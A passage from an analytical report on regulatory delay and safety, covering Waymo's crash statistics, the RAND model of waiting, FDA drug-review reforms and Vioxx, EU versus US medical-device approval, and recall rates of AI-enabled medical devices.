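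Of the 41 months in Europe, 22 passed before the UN regulation on supervised driving came into force, and testing and review took the other 19. Tesla still needed an exemption for functions that the regulation did not cover. The first 22 months are the clearest case of regulatory delay in these histories, although Tesla would have needed some of that time to adapt the system to European roads.

### What the crash data show

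Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, according to the company, including about 51 million since the end of March. Waymo compares their crashes, whoever was at fault, with police-reported crashes of human drivers in the same areas. The comparison leaves out motorways and gives more weight to the districts where Waymo's cars drive most. Waymo's published rates and reductions imply the counts below. The confidence intervals treat the human benchmark as exact.

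| Crashes involving | Waymo | Human drivers, same distance | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| An airbag deploying in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

Crashes between vehicles at intersections account for much of the difference. Waymo had 15 that caused injury, against an expected 404. The reduction was smaller for front-to-rear collisions, with 88 against an expected 169.

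The main criticism is that Waymo chose the comparison and has a commercial interest in the result. The crash reports are harder to dispute, since federal rules require every operator to file them. Waymo's staff have also published the method in a peer-reviewed journal. The human benchmark involves more judgement, because Waymo assumes that 32% of human injury crashes are never reported to the police and raises the human rate to account for them. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%.

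The benchmark also includes drunk drivers and old cars. A study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re partly answered this objection. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that the study covered 25.3 million miles and found 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers in general and 90% fewer than for drivers of the newest cars. Comparisons with professional drivers are scarcer. Chen and Shladover (2024) compared the crash rates of driverless Waymo and Cruise cars in San Francisco with those of Uber drivers there, but Waymo says no publicly verifiable source gives the crashes and mileage of taxi or ride-hailing drivers across a range of crash outcomes. Waymo's benchmark also does not account for the time of day, though crashes are more frequent late at night.

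The reduction varies from city to city, mostly because the human benchmark does. Waymo's injury-crash rate is between 0.5 and 0.9 per million miles in all five areas, while the human rate is 1.95 in Phoenix (a 71% reduction) and 6.71 in San Francisco (90%). Even so, the overall human rate would have to be overstated more than fivefold for the advantage to disappear, and none of these objections implies an error nearly that large.

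The figures are much weaker evidence about deaths. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was no deadlier than human drivers. Waymo has only now driven about that far. The most serious crash category contains only three crashes, so a few more would noticeably change the percentage, and Waymo excludes crashes from that category until it obtains the police report. Quartz (2026) also reports analysts' concern that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped.

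Crash counts also miss dangerous driving that hurts nobody. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 after its cars repeatedly passed stopped school buses.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), an independent study, compares the types of crash that driverless and human-driven cars have, based on reports from every company that files them with NHTSA. It uses no mileage figures, so it cannot show whether driverless cars crash less often, but its results agree with Waymo's on which types of crash become rarer. Waymo's safety record is still evidence only about Waymo, so a regulator could not use it to approve another company's system.

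Road regulators can measure safety directly from driving data. Americans suffer roughly one death per 100 million miles driven. At 30 miles an hour, that is about 300 times the failure rate that aviation allows for a single critical function, which is one failure in a billion hours. A large taxi fleet can drive enough miles within a few years to be compared with the human rate, but no fleet of aircraft could fly enough hours to show that a neural network meets the aviation limit. The driving data exist only because some states let driverless cars carry passengers before anyone had such data.

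### The RAND model of waiting

Kalra and David Groves, also of RAND, modelled how waiting for safer automated cars would affect road deaths in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They compared allowing the cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. In nearly all of the hundreds of scenarios they ran, which varied how fast the cars spread and improved, allowing them earlier saved more lives. The difference could reach hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years.

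If human drivers alone would cause D deaths a year, and automated cars drive a share s of all miles with a fraction q fewer deaths per mile, the automated cars save D × s × q lives a year. With 40,000 deaths, a tenth of the miles and cars that are 10% safer, they save 400 lives a year, while a country still waiting to approve them saves none. Once the cars are 75% safer and drive half the miles, they save 15,000. Early release also brings that later stage forward if the cars improve with experience on the road.

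The conclusion follows almost directly from the assumptions. Every car the permissive policy allows is already safer than the driver it replaces, so waiting can be better only if early release slows later progress. The model did not include a public backlash, which is the most likely cause of such a slowdown.

Something like this backlash followed a 2023 crash in San Francisco. A taxi from Cruise, GM's driverless-car company, hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise did not at first give officials a full account. California suspended the company's driverless permits within weeks, and GM stopped funding Cruise's taxis in December 2024. The backlash mostly affected Cruise, however, and Waymo kept expanding.

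The choice RAND modelled, between launching cars that are just 10% safer than human drivers and waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer, has hardly come up. No company is known to have asked to launch a car at the 10% level. Waymo's first peer-reviewed comparison, over 7.1 million miles, showed 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. On the roads it serves, its cars now meet RAND's 75% threshold for injury crashes and its 90% threshold for the most serious ones. The small share of miles they drive limits the benefit far more than their safety level does. At its mid-2026 pace, Waymo drives about 200 million miles a year, or 0.006% of American driving.

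### How much of the European lag is due to regulation

For supervised driving, regulation probably explains most of the lag. Ford and Tesla had working products on sale in America and wanted to sell them in Europe, but UN rules limited what a car's steering could do by itself. But type approval can be quicker. Germany approved Mercedes's Drive Pilot 11 months after the UN regulation for it came into force, while American states had no ready procedure for a car whose driver could legally look away. Mercedes is also German, and carmakers tend to launch new technology at home.

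The comparison is much weaker evidence about driverless taxis, because the companies differ as well as the rules. Germany legalised driverless vehicles in approved areas in 2021, before any company sold driverless rides in San Francisco. The EU's cap of 1,500 vehicles a year would not have stopped a city service, since Waymo's whole fleet was about 2,500 cars in late 2025. Europe had no company with a comparable system, and the American and Chinese leaders started in their home markets. Chinese cities license operators one by one, and Baidu was selling fully driverless rides in two of them by August 2022, so prior approval does not by itself keep driverless taxis off the road.

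Cities and liability rules differ too. Phoenix has wide, straight streets and little rain, while many European city centres have neither. American companies can be sued for very large damages, which may lead them to test more than the law requires. In Germany, the vehicle's owner is generally liable for injuries regardless of fault, and compulsory insurance pays. It is unclear which system makes companies more cautious.

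Comparing two U.S. cities removes some of these differences. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public near Phoenix in October 2020 and received permission to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco in August 2023, 34 months later. California's regulators caused only part of that delay. They had let Cruise charge for driverless rides in June 2022, and they took about eight months to approve Waymo's request. Much of the rest was Waymo's preparation for a harder city, which it would have needed under any rules.

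## Did slower drug review make drugs safer?

Drugs offer the best test of whether longer waits for approval improve safety, because the United States has both lengthened and shortened the wait. In 1962 Congress made companies prove that new drugs worked, and both testing and review took longer. In 1992 the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) shortened reviews without changing the standard of evidence. If waiting itself protects patients, drugs should have become safer after 1962 and more dangerous after 1992. Researchers have found little sign that a longer review makes a drug safer. They have found better evidence that hurried decisions and weak data make drugs more dangerous.

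### The drugs that went missing after 1962

In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure the costs and benefits of the 1962 law, which meant estimating how many new drugs companies would have introduced without it. *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, by Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, describes his model, in which companies respond after a lag to rising demand, such as a growing number of prescriptions. He fitted it to the years 1948 to 1962 and then ran it forward. According to *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020), a page by critics of the agency, the model predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, while companies actually introduced about 16.

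Peltzman then put dollar values on the change. According to Seidman's *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, he estimated that consumers gained roughly $100 million a year by buying fewer ineffective drugs, but lost $300–400 million from having fewer new drugs and less information about them, and another $50 million from weaker competition. *Trends* (1973), a sympathetic account in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, puts the net loss at 5–10% of drug spending.

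The $100 million gain is the weakest of these figures. Peltzman reasoned that if doctors had been wasting money on useless drugs, demand for a new drug would fall over its first four years as they found out. It barely fell, so he concluded that there had been little waste. The test fails if doctors don't find out. At Senate hearings in 1973, Senator Gaylord Nelson cited a drug that doctors often prescribed although most experts thought it should hardly be used. The FDA also reviewed some 3,400 products it had allowed onto the market on safety evidence alone between 1938 and 1962, and eventually judged about 1,050 of them ineffective. Many of these, however, were combinations or new versions of older drugs, and in the expert ratings that Peltzman used, fewer than a tenth of wholly new drugs were rated ineffective. His estimate of the gain is probably too low, but the true gain would have to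 be about four times as large to cancel the losses.

These sums leave out safety, so Peltzman also compared a typical drug disaster with a typical delay. He estimated that preventing another thalidomide would be worth about $100 million, while delaying a drug as important as streptomycin, an early treatment for tuberculosis, would cost about $1 billion. He thought such a delay was at least as likely as another thalidomide. Seidman calls this part of the analysis highly speculative. Peltzman thought the safest conclusion was that the law had so far neither brought significant safety benefits nor delayed any extraordinary advance.

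Thalidomide is also a poor guide to what the 1962 law added, since the FDA had kept the drug off the market under the old law. The old law did too little to control testing. Before the drug's dangers emerged, 1,200 American doctors had received more than 2.5 million "experimental" tablets and about 20,000 patients had taken them, causing deformities in ten babies. The law didn't require doctors to tell patients that the drug was experimental. Under the 1962 law, companies had to file a testing plan with the FDA before giving a drug to people, and the rules required patients' consent. Those protections apply during trials and do not depend on how long the review takes.

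At the 1973 hearings, FDA officials replied to Peltzman that the number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962 and that important drugs were still arriving at a steady rate. Peltzman's model already allowed for the earlier fall. On the second point, he later cited an unpublished version of the FDA's own list that showed a significant drop. Nelson repeatedly challenged him to name one valuable drug that Britain had and the United States lacked, and Peltzman named two beta blockers, practolol and oxprenolol. British doctors later linked practolol to severe damage to the eyes and abdomen, and its maker withdrew it from general use in 1975. William Wardell, who had counted the drugs missing from each country, examined the medical evidence and concluded that Britain had still gained more than it lost. Practolol alone does not overturn that judgement, but for several years its absence would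 have counted as a loss to American patients.

The more serious objection is that Peltzman attributed the whole shortfall of 25 drugs a year to the law. Grabowski and colleagues point out that other things changed at the same time. Researchers may have used up the easiest discoveries, and thalidomide had made companies and doctors more cautious. Better toxicology also made testing more expensive, whether or not regulators asked for it. The number of new drugs fell in Britain too, which did not require formal proof of efficacy until 1971. Much of that fall was in drugs discovered in the United States, so Britain is not a clean comparison. Even so, Peltzman probably overstated the law's effect.

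### What faster reviews were worth

The 1992 law, PDUFA, is a better test of review time because it did not change what companies had to prove. In *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005) estimated the value of the faster reviews. Using 662 new drugs, they found that approval times had been falling by about 2% a year before the law and fell considerably faster after it. From this they predicted how long the FDA would have taken to review each drug without the law.

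They then took each drug's sales over 15 years, partly actual and partly projected, and moved them later by the extra months. Later sales are worth less today, and across 284 drugs the difference came to $14 billion. Subtracting production costs and the fees left the companies with a gain of $11 billion. Patients gain the value of a drug to them beyond its price, but nobody observes that value. The lowest estimate assumes patients gain only after the patent expires. The highest assumes they also gain half as much as the companies while the patent lasts, and more after it expires than in the lowest estimate.

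| | Lowest case | Highest case |
|---|---|---|
| Gain to companies | $11 billion | $11 billion |
| Gain to patients | $7 billion | $19 billion |
| Total (rounded separately) | $18 billion | $31 billion |
| Equivalent life-years at $100,000 each | 180,000 | 310,000 |
| Equivalent life-years at $300,000 each | 60,000 | 103,000 |

The life-years are dollars divided by an assumed value for a year of life, not a count of lives saved, so earlier sales of an allergy pill count in the same way as earlier sales of a cancer drug. The method also counts a new drug's sales in full even if it mostly replaced an older drug that worked about as well. On the other hand, a drug that saves lives may be worth far more than its price.

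To estimate the harm, Philipson and colleagues took the nine drugs submitted in PDUFA's first ten years and later withdrawn for safety reasons. They assumed that the FDA would never have approved any of them without PDUFA, and that the drugs had helped nobody. They counted 3,252 deaths in the FDA's database of side effects, which relies largely on voluntary reports, and compared each victim's age with normal life expectancy to estimate the life-years lost. The total was about 55,600, which they called an extreme upper bound.

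In *Is the Food and Drug Administration Safe and Effective?*, Philipson and Sun (2007) estimate that faster drug review produced a gain of $18–31 billion and a safety cost of at most $5.6–16.6 billion. The gain looks much larger than the loss only if a life-year is worth $100,000. At $300,000, the lowest estimate of the gain is 60,000 life-years, barely more than the loss.

The larger problem is that the "upper bound" includes only reported deaths. *Timing of New Black Box Warnings and Withdrawals for Prescription Medications* (Lasser, Allen and colleagues, 2002) cites an estimate that fewer than one in ten adverse reactions reach the FDA's reporting system.

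### Vioxx

Merck sold the painkiller Vioxx for arthritis from May 1999 until September 2004, when it withdrew the drug because a trial had shown that it raised the risk of heart attacks. Philipson and colleagues counted 1,349 reported deaths.

David Graham, a drug-safety scientist at the FDA, and his colleagues instead used medical records from a large Californian health plan to compare patients who took Vioxx with patients who took similar painkillers. In 2005 they estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 serious heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the United States. About 44% of such events are fatal, which implies about 39,000 to 62,000 deaths, or 29 to 46 times the reported number.

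At Philipson and colleagues' average of 16.2 years lost per death, Vioxx alone caused the loss of 627,000 to 998,000 life-years, worth $32–232 billion under their range of dollar values and discount rates. The 2008 journal version of their study put PDUFA's net benefit at $14–31 billion. Subtracting the Vioxx loss from even the top of that range leaves a net loss of $1–201 billion.

FDA officials did not accept the estimate of deaths. Sandra Kweder, a senior official, said that these were not real deaths but the product of a mathematical model. Graham's figure is an estimate, and nobody could list the victims, because heart attacks are common among older people with arthritis. The victims of this approved drug were therefore almost as hard to identify as those of a delay, contrary to the usual claim that victims of wrongful approval are easy to see.

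The estimate could also be too high. People who have heart attacks tend to be in worse health than others their age, so the average victim may have lost fewer than 16.2 years. But a tenth of the lower figure would still be 63,000 life-years, more than the supposed upper bound for all nine drugs together.

It is much less clear that PDUFA caused these deaths. The net loss follows only if the FDA would have refused Vioxx without the law, which seems unlikely. Merck sold the drug in more than 80 countries, and PDUFA applied only in the US. In 2000 a large Merck trial found several times as many heart attacks among patients on Vioxx as among those on naproxen, an older painkiller. The FDA saw that result and changed the label in 2002 but left the drug on the market, so it would probably have approved Vioxx after a slower review too.

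PDUFA more plausibly brought the approval forward. Estimates by Philipson and colleagues imply that without the law, a priority review in 1999 would have taken roughly 13 months, instead of the six that Vioxx took. The drug was on sale for 64 months, so the seven extra months were about 11% of that time. If the deaths were spread evenly over the 64 months, PDUFA was responsible for about 11% of them. The table shows what share of the deaths would have been enough to cancel the law's benefits, using a 3% discount rate.

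| Value of a life-year | Cost of all Vioxx deaths | PDUFA's gain | Share of the deaths that would cancel the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $49–77 billion | $18–31 billion | 23–64% |
| $300,000 | $146–232 billion | $18–31 billion | 8–21% |

At 11%, PDUFA still comes out ahead in nearly every case, though the margin is thin at the higher value of a life-year. Even 11% may be too high, because the trial that ended Vioxx's sales began after the drug was approved. If a later launch had also delayed the trial, the same deaths might have happened seven months later.

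### Decisions just before a deadline

In a 2008 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn compared drugs that the FDA had approved in the two months before a PDUFA deadline with drugs it had approved at other times. Fourteen of the 97 drugs approved close to the deadline (14%) later left the market for safety reasons or received a new black-box warning, the most serious warning on an American drug label, compared with seven of the other 216 (3%). They found no relation between the length of the review and later problems.

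FDA staff disputed the analysis in print the same year. Carpenter returned to the question with different colleagues, including Chattopadhyay, in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, using a larger set of 1,034 new drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. They first tested whether deadlines had changed when the FDA made its decisions. Before PDUFA, approvals did not cluster in month six of a priority review. Under the six-month deadline, a drug still awaiting a decision was about eight times as likely to win approval in month six as in month four, and the chance then fell sharply. For standard reviews, approvals clustered in month 12 while the deadline was 12 months, and in month 10 after Congress shortened it to ten. It is hard to see what besides the deadlines could have caused this pattern.

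The safety findings come from 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007. Compared with other drugs, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 6.9 times the odds of a later safety withdrawal and 3.3 times the odds of a new black-box warning. These ratios are imprecise because withdrawals are rare. The published standard errors imply a 95% range of about 1.5 to 32 for withdrawals and 1.2 to 8.7 for warnings.

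The difference may come from the drugs rather than from rushed reviews. A drug with worrying data may take reviewers until the deadline and cause problems later, however carefully they work. Carpenter and colleagues adjusted for the disease, the drug's novelty, its priority status and the company's experience, and also compared closely matched drugs, but they acknowledge that no such method can rule out every other explanation.

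They also suggest how rushing could do harm. Reviewers usually settle the label, including its warnings, last, so work on the label is most likely to suffer. In a 2003 survey by the health department's inspector general, FDA staff complained of a rush to finalise labels. Drugs approved near a deadline also seemed less likely to have gone before an advisory committee, but the difference was statistically significant in only one of two models.

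Vioxx is in this group. Merck applied for approval on 23 November 1998, and the FDA approved the drug about six months later, just before its deadline.

### Withdrawal and warning rates

Comparing drugs from different periods is difficult because harms take years to surface. Lasser and colleagues followed the 548 new drugs that the FDA approved between 1975 and 1999. By 2000, 16 of them (2.9%) had been withdrawn for safety reasons and 45 (8.2%) had received a new black-box warning. Because some drugs had been on sale for only a year or two, the researchers adjusted for time on the market and estimated that a new drug had a 20% chance of being withdrawn or receiving such a warning within 25 years.

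Philipson and colleagues found that companies withdrew 2–3% of new drugs both before and after PDUFA, but acknowledged that with so few withdrawals, they could easily have missed a real change. Including warnings gives more cases to compare. In 2014 Cassie Frank and colleagues reported that 26.7 of every 100 drugs approved after PDUFA had been withdrawn or received a new black-box warning within 16 years, compared with 21.2 before it. The rise coincided with faster reviews, but the FDA may also have become more willing to issue warnings, particularly after Vioxx.

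Studies disagree on whether drugs with shorter reviews had more side effects later. The economist Mary Olson found in 2002 and again in 2008 that these drugs drew more reports of serious reactions. Henry Grabowski and Richard Wang, also in 2008, found no significant relationship after adjusting for how widely doctors used each drug. All three studies relied on side-effect reports to the FDA. Those reports missed most of the Vioxx deaths, and their number rises when a drug is in the news.

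A 2017 study by Nicholas Downing and colleagues helps reconcile these results. It counted withdrawals, new black-box warnings and FDA safety announcements for 222 new treatments that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. These events were 1.9 times as frequent for drugs approved close to a deadline, which supports Carpenter's finding. But they were less than half as frequent for drugs reviewed in under 200 days as for the rest. This is evidence against the idea that a longer review in itself makes drugs safer, but it does not show that faster review is safe, because the FDA may review strong applications more quickly.

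The treatments that won accelerated approval, which accepts earlier and less direct evidence of benefit, had 2.2 times as many safety events as others. Another 2017 study, by Sana Mostaghim and colleagues, found that drugs on any of the FDA's expedited routes had 38% more safety-related label changes than other drugs. Some expedited routes only shorten the review, while others reduce the evidence required. Expedited drugs also tend to treat more serious diseases, so these comparisons cannot isolate the effect of faster review or of reduced evidence.

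### More time or more evidence

Extra review time usually gives officials longer to read the same trials. Suppose a company has tested a drug on 3,000 patients, and the drug causes fatal liver damage in one in 10,000. There is a 74% chance that none of the 3,000 suffered it, in which case a longer review would not reveal the danger. The company would need to test about 30,000 patients to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case. Vioxx, by contrast, increased the risk of heart attacks, which were already common, so detecting that harm required a large comparison group.

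Post-market surveillance finds many of these harms because it covers far more patients. Lasser and colleagues found that half of all withdrawals came within two years of a drug's launch, but half of all serious label changes and withdrawals combined took more than seven years. Delaying every drug by seven years would not have revealed the same problems, because many emerged only when large numbers of people were taking the drugs.

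Sometimes a drug's application already contained evidence of its dangers. Trials had linked alosetron, a treatment for irritable bowel syndrome, to a dangerous inflammation of the colon before the FDA approved it in 2000. It left the market within the year and returned in 2002 with tighter restrictions. More deliberation over that evidence might have led reviewers to impose those restrictions from the start.

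The FDA reviewed the Covid-19 vaccines very quickly, but with a great deal of evidence. Pfizer's main trial had about 43,000 participants, and the FDA authorised the vaccine three weeks after the company applied. Even a trial of that size did not reveal the vaccine's rare risk of heart inflammation in young men, which doctors noticed only after millions had received it. Mulligan (2021), in *Peltzman Revisited*, concludes that the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. He also argues that people waiting for a treatment often turn to substitutes that the FDA does not regulate, which may be neither safe nor effective.

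## Did stricter device checks make devices safer?

Medical devices allow a comparison that drugs do not, because Europe and the United States applied different standards to the same products at the same time. Until the Medical Device Regulation took effect in 2021, a company could sell a new device in Europe once a notified body accepted that it worked as intended and was likely to be safe. Only some high-risk devices needed a clinical trial. For the riskiest devices, the FDA also required clinical evidence that they were effective. If that extra evidence protected patients, the devices that Europe admitted first should have had more safety problems later.

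### Devices that reached Europe first

Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues (2016), in *Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes*, compared the safety of 309 novel heart, orthopaedic and neurological devices that Europe approved between 2005 and 2010. They searched regulators' databases for safety alerts and recalls up to January 2016. Europe had approved 232 of the devices first, including 103 that the United States had not approved at all. Alerts or recalls affected 62 of those 232 devices (27%), compared with 11 of the 77 (14%) that the United States approved first.

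After the researchers adjusted for time, type of treatment, regulatory route and company size, the hazard ratio was 2.9 (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 6.2). At any given time after approval, a device that went to Europe first was about 2.9 times as likely to have its first alert or recall as one that didn't. For recalls alone the ratio was 4.6, according to NeuroNews International's *Medical devices available in the EU before the USA*.

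Longer time on sale is one possible explanation, since it gives a device more time to fail. The statistical method largely removes this problem by comparing devices at the same age. It does not adjust for the number of patients, however, and faults show up sooner in widely used devices. The true gap is probably larger, because devices sold only in Europe tend to have fewer users.

The choice of devices is a more serious problem. TCTMD's *Medical Devices Approved More Quickly in EU Face More Safety Alerts* reports that American approval came a median of one month after European approval for devices needing only 510(k) clearance, but 36.3 months after for those needing a new premarket approval. The riskiest devices therefore tended to reach Europe first, and risky devices fail more often under any regulator. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, a study of American products from 2008 to 2017,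 found that companies recalled devices with premarket approval at 2.7 times the rate of cleared ones, even though premarket approval is the stricter check. A difference in risk can produce a gap about as large as the one Hwang and colleagues found. They adjusted for the approval route, but devices on the same route still vary greatly in risk and in how well developed they are.

Incomplete reporting probably hides some of the problems with devices in Europe. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform*, a systematic review, describes a British study in which researchers asked the makers of 192 devices subject to official alerts for basic information, such as which body had approved the device. Only four makers supplied it. Manufacturers' safety notices in Britain also rose from 62 in 2006 to 757 in 2010, which is much more likely to reflect better reporting than a twelvefold rise in faults.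 A device sold only in Europe had no FDA record to fill the gaps, so the researchers may have missed some of its alerts.

Devices that went to Europe first probably had more safety problems, but the 2.9 figure is a rough estimate, and some of the difference comes from the kinds of device in each group. The American group had only 11 cases, and five more would have raised its rate from 14% to 21%. The study also counts a minor alert the same as the withdrawal of a dangerous implant, so it cannot show how many patients were hurt.

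Part of the American advantage also came from approving devices after Europe did. The FDA approved 129 of the devices that Europe had approved first, and by then European patients had already used them, in some cases for years. If Europe had waited as long as the United States, neither would have had the other's experience to learn from.

### What stent trials taught doctors

Most of the extra American evidence was about whether devices work well, which recalls cannot show. In *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, Grennan and Town (2020) estimated the value of that evidence for coronary stents, small tubes that hold open narrowed heart arteries. Their data cover the monthly prices and quantities of stents used by many American and European hospitals between 2004 and 2013.

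European doctors could choose from an average of 39 stents and American doctors from 11. Four-fifths of the stents on sale in Europe never reached the United States, though these made up only 23% of the stents European doctors implanted. The rest reached the United States ten months later than Europe. But American doctors had more evidence about the stents they implanted. Researchers had published a clinical trial for 85% of the FDA-approved stents, but for only 20% of those sold only in Europe. The published trials averaged 1,313 patients for the FDA-approved stents and 280 for the Europe-only ones. The larger trials took about nine months longer, which adds roughly $14 million to the cost of a stent's trial at the industry's estimate of $1.6 million a month.

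To find out whether doctors valued the information, Grennan and Town compared stents already on sale in Europe that were going through American trials with those that were not. The stents in trials were better on average from the start, but variation in usage suggested that doctors were about equally uncertain about both groups. As the trials went on, usage of the stents in trials rose and became steadier, while usage of the others did neither. European doctors were evidently learning from the American trials. They learned practically nothing from their own use of the stents, since nobody systematically linked each stent to the patient's later outcomes.

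The two economists then built a model to find the best amount of testing:

1. A company invents a stent whose quality nobody knows exactly.
2. The regulator sets a statistical standard of proof. A higher standard requires more patients, which makes the trial longer and more expensive.
3. Doctors update their view of the stent when the results appear. They dislike risk, so they prefer a well-tested stent to an untested one with the same expected quality.
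4. Longer trials therefore make each stent more valuable to its users, but stents arrive later and some companies never enter the market.

In the model, the best policy maximises total surplus, which is the benefit to users beyond what they pay plus the makers' profits. Europe could have gained 3–7% in surplus by requiring more testing before sale, and surplus peaked with trials at least 16 to 17 months longer than Europe required. American policy was statistically indistinguishable from the best one, though this does not show that the FDA's requirements were optimal. Europe also gained from American strictness, and its surplus would have fallen by 6.4% if the United States had lowered its requirements to the European level.

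Grennan and Town caution against applying this result too widely. Both regions required evidence of safety, so the comparison cannot show the value of a stricter safety standard or the effect of having none. The result is about requiring extra evidence of effectiveness, for one product in one decade. They also assume that once the trials required for European sale are over, makers know no more than doctors about a stent's quality. This is reasonable for stents because specialists follow the research closely, but it may not hold for products whose makers can hide bad results.

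In the model, the best length for trials before sale is shorter when trials are more expensive, and longer when the products already available are better, because patients then lose less by waiting. Collecting data after launch could replace some of this testing. If doctors learned as much from that data as from trials, at no extra cost, surplus would rise by 15–18%. That is an extreme case, but it indicates how much Europe lost by not tracking the results of the stents it admitted early.

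### Devices that moved to a lighter class

The FDA has also relaxed its rules for some devices. In *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers (2025), an economist at Indiana University, studied what happened afterward. American law sorts devices into three classes. Class III devices generally need premarket approval, Class II devices usually need 510(k) clearance, and makers of most Class I devices only have to register. Rogers looked at 12 types of device, including soft contact lenses, that the FDA had moved from Class III to Class II on its own initiative, and a larger group of types, including ventilator tubing, that it had moved from Class II to Class I. Rogers compared each type, before and after the change, with similar types that had kept their class.

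After device types moved from Class III to Class II, patent filings and submissions of new devices rose by at least 140% relative to every comparison group. The entry rate of new companies rose sevenfold, though from only one company per device type every ten years. The smallest and least experienced companies responded most. Serious injuries showed no consistent change, but Rogers's preferred comparison suggests a rise in hospitalisations large enough to matter. The study covered only 12 device types, so it could easily have missed a moderate increase in harm.

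More surprisingly, hospitalisations linked to devices fell by 61–71% after the FDA moved them from Class II to Class I. Deaths seem to have fallen too, though they were already rare. Rogers attributes this mainly to legal liability. A company with a cleared device could often defend itself in court by showing that it had followed the FDA's rules, and it lost this defence when the FDA stopped reviewing the device. Safety improved most at large companies, which have assets that injured patients can claim, whereas a small company can go bankrupt instead of paying damages. In 2015 the FDA deregulated another group of devices, whose makers had already lost this defence, and safety did not change.

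In *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, slides on an earlier draft of Rogers's study, Fiedler points to a weakness in the injury data. The FDA's database of adverse events has included reports from hospitals since 1991, from distributors since 1993 and from manufacturers only since 1996. Many of the moves to Class I happened at about that time, so few reports exist from before the change, and the comparison groups may have been affected differently. The current version of the study partly answers this objection. For 15 device types, Rogers could divide injuries by the number of medical procedures, and the fall remained. The 61–71% figure is still too uncertain to treat as a precise effect of deregulation, and it is safer to conclude that ending review for these devices did no visible harm.

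Fiedler, of the Brookings Institution, also doubts that the results for Class III apply to other devices in that class, because the FDA chose to move the ones that looked safest. Rogers accepts that the estimates hold only for the kind of device the agency was willing to move.

Age seems to explain much of the difference between Rogers's results and those for stents. The longer a type of device had been in use before the FDA relaxed the rules, the better its safety record afterwards. On Rogers's fitted lines, relaxing the rules does no harm to safety after about 30 years of use for types moved out of Class III, and about 63 years for types moved out of Class II. Younger types tended to become more dangerous. The exact ages are uncertain, but the pattern makes sense. Engineers and doctors know how an old device fails, so a new trial would teach them little, but they could not have known how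 a new stent would fail.

Most AI devices are young by this measure. The oldest on the FDA's list dates from 1995, and the agency authorised nearly all the others in the past decade. Rogers's findings are therefore weak evidence for ending the review of AI devices, though they could become stronger evidence for well-established uses such as marking fractures. The liability argument is also weaker for start-ups that could not pay large damages.

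### Which AI devices companies recall

Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, examined the 903 AI devices on the FDA's list at the end of August 2024. Companies had recalled 43 of them (4.8%), at a median of 1.2 years after authorisation. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, searched the recall database three months later and found recalls for 60 of 950 devices (6.3%). These devices had 182 recalls in total, 109 of them for errors in diagnosis or measurement.

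These recall rates are typical of cleared devices. Lee and colleagues' figures imply that companies recall about 8% of AI devices within five years. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* found a rate of 12.6% within nine years for all cleared devices, or about 7% within five if recalls happen at a steady rate. But AI recalls came sooner, with 43% happening within a year of clearance, roughly double the share for 510(k) devices in general.

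Recalls were more common among devices with less evidence behind them. The table uses counts from *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which covers the same 903 devices.

| Group | Devices | Recalled | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA documents report a clinical study | 505 | 13 | 2.6% |
| Documents state that there was none | 218 | 17 | 7.8% |
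| Documents do not say | 180 | 13 | 7.2% |
| Software only | 664 | 14 | 2.1% |
| Software combined with hardware | 239 | 29 | 12.1% |

The first three rows show nearly a threefold difference. After adjusting for the year, the medical specialty and the type of company, Lee and colleagues found that devices without clinical validation still had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7). But they did not adjust for hardware, which the last two rows show to be at least as important. A scanner with AI inside can overheat or break, and companies may be less likely to run a clinical study of a scanner than of a diagnostic program.

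Ren and colleagues did adjust for hardware, and found a smaller effect of evidence. Combining software with hardware multiplied the rate of recall by about 4.5. Missing information about a clinical study multiplied it by 1.39, with a 95% interval from 0.84 to 3.52, which includes no effect. They still count this as an increased risk because they require only an 80% probability that the ratio is above one. But they also adjusted for problems that users and manufacturers reported after launch. If poor testing leads to such problems, and these lead to recalls, this adjustment hides part of the harm from poor testing. The true effect probably lies between the two estimates.

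Publicly traded companies made 53% of the AI devices in Lee and colleagues' study but accounted for 92% of the recalls. They suggest that investors may press these companies to launch too early. Alternatively, the companies' products may have more users, who find more faults, and large companies may have better systems for handling complaints. Neither study counted how many patients each device had served.

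Low recall rates are weak evidence that AI devices are safe. Insurance claims suggest that many of these devices have few users, so they would draw few complaints even if they were faulty. Mistakes can also go unnoticed when a doctor is meant to check the output. If the software and the radiologist both miss a tumour, the patient may learn of it a year later, and few people would think to report the software.

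### What a clearance certifies

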